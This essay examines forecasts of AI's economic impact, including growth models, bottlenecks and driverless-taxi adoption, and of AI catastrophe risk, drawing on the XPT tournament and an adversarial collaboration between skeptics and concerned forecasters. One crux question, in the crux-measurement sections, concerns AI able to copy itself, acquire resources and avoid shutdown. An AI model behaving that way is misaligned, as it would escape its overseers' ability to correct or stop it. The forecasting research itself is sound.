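Here A is the level of technology, K is capital such as machines, and L is labor. If α is a third, doubling the machines while keeping the same workers raises output by only 26 percent. If AI can do all the work, it counts as capital, labor drops out of the formula, and α is effectively 1. Doubling the machines then doubles output, and investing that output produces rapid growth.

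Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that this requires α to be exactly 1. If α is even slightly below 1, growth eventually slows to an ordinary rate, and if it is above 1, output becomes infinite. This is a good objection to predictions of endless explosive growth, but a weaker one to predictions of a burst. Suppose capital is growing by 30 percent a year and nothing wears out. After capital has increased tenfold, it will still be growing by about 27 percent a year if α is 0.95, and by 15 percent if α is 0.7.

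### Which bottlenecks would remain

Even a few tasks that AI can't do could hold back the rest of the economy. Suppose production needs every task in fixed proportions, and AI takes over nine-tenths of the work at almost no cost. If everyone moves to the remaining tenth, output can rise tenfold but can't rise further until people get faster at those tasks. A tenfold rise is growth of 12 percent a year if it takes 20 years, and less than 5 percent if it takes 50. So bottlenecks could rule out Hanson's forecast and still let growth exceed 2 percent. The growth rate depends largely on how long people take to change jobs and reorganize their work.

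Some bottlenecks are physical. Economists in the survey pointed out that power plants, data centers and robotic factories take years to build. As an example of an institutional bottleneck, Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They add that in fields such as law, both sides may use AI to produce more work for each other, with little benefit to anyone else.

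Better AI could loosen the physical limits by designing cheaper power plants or running construction robots. It's harder to see how AI would speed up a legislature or persuade patients to trust a new treatment. But a country that removed such barriers could grow faster than countries that kept them, which would put pressure on those countries to remove them too.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are one example of a dispute about adoption. LEAP's first survey asked what share of American ride-hailing trips would be in cars that can drive without a human backup, at least within a limited area. The share was 0.27 percent in the last quarter of 2024, based on figures from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company.

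Dan Mayland, who had been much bolder than the median expert about mathematics, was more cautious about driverless taxis. In his interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, he said he looked at how other technologies spread. Adoption usually follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a rapid rise and then a leveling off. He thought driverless taxis were near the start of the steep part and assumed that their share would double every year. Starting from 0.27 percent in 2024, the share would reach 2.2 percent in 2027 and 17.3 percent in 2030. The median expert forecast for 2027 was 7.3 percent, which would require the share to triple every year.

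Neither rule can continue indefinitely, because the share can't pass 100 percent. In the simplest S-curve, the odds rise by a constant factor instead of the share:

| Rule | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Share doubles every year | 2.2% | 17.3% |
| Odds double every year | 2.1% | 14.8% |
| Share triples every year | 7.3% | 197% |
| Odds triple every year | 6.8% | 66% |

The shape of the curve hardly matters for 2027, so the dispute was almost entirely about the growth rate. Mayland thought the experts had assumed that driverless cars would spread as fast as AI improved. He compared AI's capabilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, as companies expand city by city and deal with one regulation after another.

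Waymo at first grew faster than either forecast implied. Its co-chief executive said trips had quadrupled in 2025 and would pass a million a week by the end of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). If the fourfold increase applies to the last quarter of 2025 and the whole market stayed the same size, the driverless share was about 1.1 percent by the end of that year.

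Growth then slowed in California. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, up 50 percent in a year. But third-quarter rides were 3 percent below the second quarter's, after Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months. Mayland had considered such a setback and said that a flat year would change his forecast dramatically. It would halve his 2030 figure to 8.6 percent.

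Waymo's cars also drove 18 percent more miles in the third quarter than in the second, and nearly half of all its miles had no passenger. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between deploying a technology and using it.

The latest market shares are for individual cities. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*, cites an estimate by the research firm YipitData that robotaxis had 15 percent of the value of bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 percent in Phoenix. These cities alone would produce a national share of 7.3 percent only if they had nearly half of the country's ride-hailing business.

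So Mayland's forecast for 2027 looks more accurate than the experts'. Growth of 50 percent a year from 1.1 percent at the end of 2025 would give 2.4 percent two years later, while reaching the experts' 7.3 percent would require growth of 160 percent a year. But Waymo is expanding into new cities, so national growth is probably faster than California's, and Mayland's 2.2 percent may be somewhat low.

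### What economists and the LEAP panel expect

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected AI to improve a great deal. On average, they gave a 61 percent chance that progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid, including 14 percent for rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. That scenario is close to what Davidson's argument requires.

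Even if that happened, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent in 2050, with an 80 percent range from 1 to 7 percent. The forecast effects on work were larger. In the forecasts for this scenario that Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists, the share of adults working or looking for work falls from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050, and unemployment rises from 4 to 6 percent.

In an earlier survey, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth per person would average under 5 percent until 2100. Davidson gave this survey less weight, partly because nobody had prompted the experts to think about advanced AI. Karger and colleagues later prompted economists to do so, and their forecasts rose by only one point, so this reason for discounting the survey now looks weaker. But some of these economists argued that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth,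 which is the base rate of the first class. Their forecasts therefore partly show which class economists prefer, not that it's the right one.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the wide range of growth forecasts largely to AI researchers expecting AGI while most economists do not. But Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about the long run came from people's views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not from how soon they expected it. They also found larger differences within groups than between them.

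Capability and adoption therefore need separate forecasts, and usually separate reference classes. Suppose one person gives rapid AI progress a 50 percent chance, and explosive growth a 10 percent chance if that progress happens. Another gives 14 and 36 percent. Both think explosive growth is about 5 percent likely, but a breakthrough in AI should change the second person's forecast much more. Recent trends in AI performance bear on the first number in each pair. The second depends on how earlier technologies spread and whether AI would remove the usual limits.

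Todd reports that most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 percent. They underestimated adoption too, though by less than they underestimated AI's test scores.

At the 15 largest technology companies, people with up to a year's experience made up 7 percent of new hires in late 2025, compared with 15 percent in 2019 and 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median forecasts for 2040 of 7.8 percent from experts and 10 percent from superforecasters. Some forecasters blamed AI for the low figure and others blamed the wider economy, so an accurate forecast wouldn't show which explanation was right.

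The same problem affects research on jobs. Karger and colleagues cite one study that found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Another found similar declines in Denmark, but these were largely unrelated to whether a worker's employer had adopted AI.

Local effects may be easier to see. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived. This is consistent with driverless competition, but a comparison over time can't rule out other causes.

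### What would distinguish the two classes

AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP, but this barely helps forecasters choose between the classes. AI would have little effect at this stage if it were like electricity, and also if it were about to start a new growth era but couldn't yet replace most workers.

A better sign would be whether industries run mostly by AI keep growing quickly once they are large. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* described an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. Once it made up a tenth of the economy, it would add about five percentage points to annual growth, and more each year after that. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $100 billion a year equals about 0.3 percent of American GDP. If it doubled every year, it would reach 10 percent in about five years. Revenue overstates what a company adds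 to GDP, so the effect on growth would come later than that.

| What to watch | More like electricity | More like farming or industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run industries | Growth slows while they are still a small part of the economy | They keep doubling every year or two as they get large |
| Research done by AI | Discoveries speed up, but products and construction don't | Discoveries make AI, factories and power cheaper, which pays for more research |
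| Human work | People remain necessary for many tasks | Companies expand quickly without hiring |
| US growth | Stays below about 5 percent | Exceeds 7 percent for several years |

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself without people. But they still expect outside bottlenecks to slow its effects, so faster AI research wouldn't settle the disagreement unless it also sped up building.

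Data centers provide an early measure of that. The median LEAP expert expected the capacity of the largest kind to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, doubling about every four and a half years. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would double every 2.6 years. If companies can't expand data centers that quickly, even with enormous demand for AI, the rest of the economy is unlikely to grow that fast soon.

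## AI catastrophe: classes that debate did not reconcile

Forecasts of whether AI will kill everyone are even further apart than forecasts of its effect on economic growth. Economists can start from 150 years of growth statistics, but people forecasting extinction from AI have no past cases. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that in the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3 percent.

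The gap between superforecasters and experts remained even though the tournament gave them plenty of opportunity to persuade one another. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone and then discussed the questions with people of their own type. The organizers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and finally showed everyone the other groups' forecasts and arguments.

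Pandemics are easier to forecast because both sides can look at the same records. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and experts both expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030. The World Health Organization has been able to declare such emergencies since 2007. By 2022, three of them (swine flu, Ebola in West Africa and Covid-19) had each killed at least that many people, which implies 1.6 every eight years.

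No pandemic has caused human extinction, so forecasting one that would still requires extrapolation, and records of past pandemics are a poor guide to engineered viruses. Experts in the XPT also gave higher chances than superforecasters did of extinction from biological threats and nuclear weapons, but Rosenberg and colleagues found a much larger difference for AI.

### Eight weeks of argument

Some critics thought the XPT had spread its discussions over too many questions, or lacked experts who could make the case for AI risk. So in April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration on AI alone, in which people who disagreed worked together to find evidence that would change their minds.

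The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who were expected to give more than 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. They argued on a forum and had regular video calls with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarize the other's view. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

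| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began.

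Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either. At the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and its list closely matched the other group's own. The researchers had chosen participants because they disagreed, so the gap is wider than is usual among informed people. The final medians differ by a factor of about 170, compared with eight in the XPT.

The groups disagreed less about whether AI would become powerful. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would surpass people's cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas. They also gave similar chances of some very bad outcome over the next thousand years, but expected it at different times. The outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being:

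| When a bad outcome occurs | Skeptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

Some of this agreement comes from including milder outcomes. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 1 and 32 percent. The choice of outcome also matters to people who worry about AI. In a comment on the summary *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and said the focus on extinction might be misleading.

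### A slow world or a smarter species

The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the arrival of a more intelligent species, when humans spread across the world and large mammals died out on most continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone or that people will survive alongside something smarter than they are.

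The skeptics' reference class is hard to define. If its members are years of human history, it contains roughly 300,000 years without a human extinction, and Laplace's rule gives a 0.03 percent chance of one in the 77 years from 2023 to 2100. But nearly all of those 300,000 years came before AI existed, so they are evidence about natural risks such as asteroids and volcanoes rather than about AI. The record would also contain no human extinctions however high the risk had been, because people can only look back on a history in which humans survived.

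New technologies are a more relevant class. The skeptics argued that they take longer to develop and spread than people expect, and many have. This is a good reason to doubt early dates, but weaker evidence that AI will be harmless, because earlier technologies did not pursue goals of their own. The skeptics also mentioned false alarms such as Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Y2K is an ambiguous example because programmers had spent years fixing the software.

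Humans did all the displacing in the class of displaced species, so the class is effectively smaller than it looks. The extinctions in Australia, North America and South America are closer to a single case as evidence of what a more intelligent newcomer does, although someone studying mammals would treat them as separate cases.

The extinction rate also depends on which species one counts. Every other human species is gone, as are many of the largest mammals, but fewer than 100 of roughly 6,000 mammal species have died out since 1500. A skeptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake asked who would bother to hunt down every last cockroach. Many of the extinctions took centuries or longer, so even a high rate would be weak evidence about the chance of human extinction by 2100.

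AI also fits this class poorly. People design AI systems and can test them before release, whereas mammoths had no influence on how humans developed. By Yudkowsky's test, the comparison looks more like an analogy than a reference class. A concerned participant could answer that the relevant feature is the gap in intelligence, but then the two sides are arguing about which features to compare, as Hanson and Yudkowsky did.

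One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 22.9 to 17.5 percent because of evidence about a reference class. They had been using the fate of other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared, and found evidence that this record was "substantially less bleak" than expected. No other participant cited evidence about a reference class as a reason for changing a forecast.

The groups also assumed different default outcomes. Skeptics listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive. If five independent conditions are each 60 percent likely, the chance that all five hold is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. The risk of extinction is then about 8 percent if extinction requires all five, but 92 percent if survival does.

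### Measuring a crux

Since neither side accepted the other's starting point, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes, questions whose answers people expected to change their forecasts of catastrophe. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into 37 forecasting questions, nearly all of which resolve by 2030. Participants estimated the probability of the event in each question and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. Together with their overall forecast of catastrophe, these numbers determine their forecast if the event doesn't happen.

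For example, a concerned participant thinks a catastrophe is 25 percent likely. A crux has a 20 percent chance of happening, and would lower that forecast to 6.2 percent. The forecast must then rise to 29.7 percent if the crux doesn't happen, because the two possible forecasts have to average out to the present one:

0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

The value of information measures how much the answer would improve the participant's forecast, on average. It uses the log score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If an answer moves a forecast from p to q, the expected improvement is

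q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With base-10 logarithms, this is 0.0536 for the move to 6.2 percent and 0.0025 for the move to 29.7 percent. Their probability-weighted average is 0.0127. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.244, so this crux is worth about 5 percent as much. The expected Brier score falls by a similar proportion, 4.7 percent, from 0.1875 to 0.1787.

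For the median concerned participant, the most informative crux question was worth 5.3 percent as much as knowing for certain whether an AI catastrophe would occur. For the median skeptic, it was worth 9.5 percent. The most informative question could differ from person to person.

Someone with a very low forecast can't expect to change it much. A skeptic at 0.1 percent can give at most a 10 percent chance to ending up at 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent. One skeptic noticed this during a call, after saying there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. They realized that the forecast must already be too low and raised it tenfold.

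The table gives the median answers to five of the questions. Each median can come from a different forecaster, so the figures in a row may not average out as a single forecaster's would.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned / skeptics | Concerned forecast if yes / no | Skeptics' forecast if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
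| The median XPT superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

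Among questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the alignment researchers became much less worried, the median skeptic wouldn't change their forecast at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated their peers' opinions as a sign of what else had happened by 2030. But this also means each group trusted its own experts to interpret the evidence and mostly distrusted the other group's.

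### The best shared crux

The value of discrimination measures how much two people's disagreement would shrink, on average, once they learned the answer to a question. It is negative if they would disagree more. For forecasts p and q, the disagreement is

(p − q) × (log odds of p − log odds of q)

The METR question was the best shared crux, and came first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. For the median pair, Blake and a concerned participant called Yael, the forecasts were:

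| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15 percent chance and Yael gave it 31.5 percent. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 22 percent. At that probability, their disagreement shrinks by 5.35 percent on average. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to 1.2 percentage points, though weighting the gaps in the table directly gives 1.0.

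If METR finds these abilities, which could happen at any time, Blake and Yael will disagree more than they do now. Their views will move closer only if METR hasn't found the abilities by the end of 2030, because Yael would then worry less.

Participants within a group could interpret the same event in opposite ways. One concerned participant would lower their forecast from 60 to 3 percent if METR found these abilities, reasoning that an AI willing to display them openly would probably be aligned with human goals. A skeptic would raise theirs from 0.02 to 5 percent, fearing an AI that could spread like a virus.

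People within each group also disagreed about what rapid economic growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 participants thought that growth of more than 15 percent in the world economy in a single year would mean a higher risk, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four saw no connection. The groups differed on how likely such growth was. The median concerned participant gave a 43 percent chance that it would happen by 2070, compared with 2 percent for the median skeptic.

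One concerned participant would forecast a 60 percent risk of catastrophe with explosive growth and 14 percent without it, since growth would show that AI was powerful. Another would forecast 1 percent with it and 20 percent without it. The growth question counted only production by AI under human control, so for this participant growth would show that people could control AI. Agreement about explosive growth therefore wouldn't settle the dispute over catastrophe.

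It is also doubtful whether people know how they would react to future events. Few concerned participants expected new AI policies to change their forecasts much, but policy attention did change three of their forecasts substantially during the project. Participants also answered a question twice about whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant would forecast a 37 percent risk if the disasters happened. After about an hour's thought, the figure was 17 percent, which meant that the disasters would now lower the forecast instead of raising it.

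### A crux that has already happened

The mathematics question was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved Hilbert problems or one of the unsolved Millennium problems. It has in substance been answered. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both the Hilbert and Millennium lists, in November. The question has no two-year wait, unlike the LEAP question, and requires only that a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers agree that prompts to an AI produced the key pieces of a solution.

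This event surprised nearly everyone who forecast AI progress. The skeptics forecast it better, giving it a 20 percent chance when the concerned participants gave it 10 percent. But the result should hardly affect the dispute. According to the participants' own conditional forecasts, the median concerned participant would now put the chance of AI catastrophe at 20 percent instead of 24, and the median skeptic at 0.12 percent instead of 0.10. The median pair expected to disagree 1.6 percent more once they knew whether the event had happened.

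### Do better forecasters see less risk?

Participants' accuracy on the questions that have resolved also gives little basis for choosing between the groups. The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The tournament is weak evidence that accuracy and views on risk are unrelated, because its questions barely separated good forecasters from bad ones. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Still, nobody can cite the accuracy scores to show that the skeptics or the experts are right about extinction.

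Which group has the better record might also depend on which questions one counts. Experts did better on AI benchmarks, and superforecasters did better on hydrogen costs and carbon capture. Anyone who weights the groups by their records has to decide which of these questions most resemble one about AI catastrophe. That is another choice of reference class, and each side can find questions that favor it.

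*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, but describes extending track-record methods to long-term questions as an open problem. The XPT questions that resolve in 2030 will provide a somewhat longer test, showing whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views on extinction.

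### The argument that no class fits

Narayanan and Kapoor went further in a 2024 essay, arguing that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from a physical model. AI extinction has neither a suitable reference class nor such a model, so they consider the published numbers personal judgments. Nobody can check how good people are at such judgments, because the events are unique or extremely rare. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the lack of a class is a matter of degree, since forecasters must also use judgment to pick classes for political events.

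Estimates of existential risk from AI appear to be unstable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed. Those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, so the paper argues that more examples would probably not lower AI researchers' estimates drastically.

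One reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk, since a government that leaves AI unregulated is also acting on a view of it. Stating the probability at least lets people challenge that view. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* makes a more modest case for using researchers' forecasts alongside hardware trends, economic analysis and the views of skilled forecasters.

Some policies may not depend on a precise estimate of the risk. One skeptic in the collaboration thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60 percent of humanity dying was 1 percent or 25 percent, because both were "too damn high".

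Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about policies that would be justified at a risk of 20 percent but not at 0.1 percent. A government couldn't determine from the collaboration which figure to use. But the same argument applies to low forecasts. If there is no sound basis for a forecast of 20 percent, a government can't treat a forecast of 0.12 percent as a reason to do nothing.

### Averaging the two camps

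A government might try to avoid choosing by averaging the forecasts. For the XPT medians of 0.38 and 3 percent, the arithmetic mean is 1.7 percent and the geometric mean of odds is 1.1 percent, so the rule makes little difference. It makes a huge difference for the 22 final forecasts in the collaboration:

| Rule | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 11.9% |
| Median | 2.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.2% |
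| The same, with log odds multiplied by 1.5 | 0.13% |

The highest figure is about 90 times the lowest. Extremizing produces nearly the same number as the median skeptic's forecast, although half the participants forecast 2.4 percent or more. Extremizing is also the hardest rule to justify here, because the participants disagreed about the starting point and had all seen much the same evidence.

The geometric mean depends heavily on two skeptics who said one in a million. If both had said one in a billion, it would fall to 0.6 percent, while the arithmetic mean and the median would stay the same. The median is sensitive to how many people from each group take part, because it falls in the gap between the groups. Adding two typical skeptics would lower it to about 1.6 percent, and adding two typical concerned participants would raise it to 5.7 percent. The researchers chose to recruit 11 skeptics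 and 11 concerned participants, so none of these figures measures what informed people in general believe.

An average can still be useful to someone who has decided how much to trust each side. A person who gives the concerned view (20 percent) a weight of w and the skeptical view (0.12 percent) the rest should forecast

20w + 0.12(1 − w) percent

Weighting the two views equally gives a forecast of 10 percent. Giving the concerned view only 5 percent of the weight gives 1.1 percent, about nine times the median skeptic's forecast. To give the concerned view some weight and still stay at 0.12 percent, a skeptic would have to give it less than 0.6 percent. That is very high confidence to base on a reference class as loosely defined as a world that usually changes slowly. The class of displaced species doesn't justify equal weights either, because it amounts to roughly one case.

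One skeptic noticed that most people had given higher numbers, cited the wisdom of crowds, and doubled their own forecast to 0.02 percent. The median of all 22 forecasts was about a hundred times higher.
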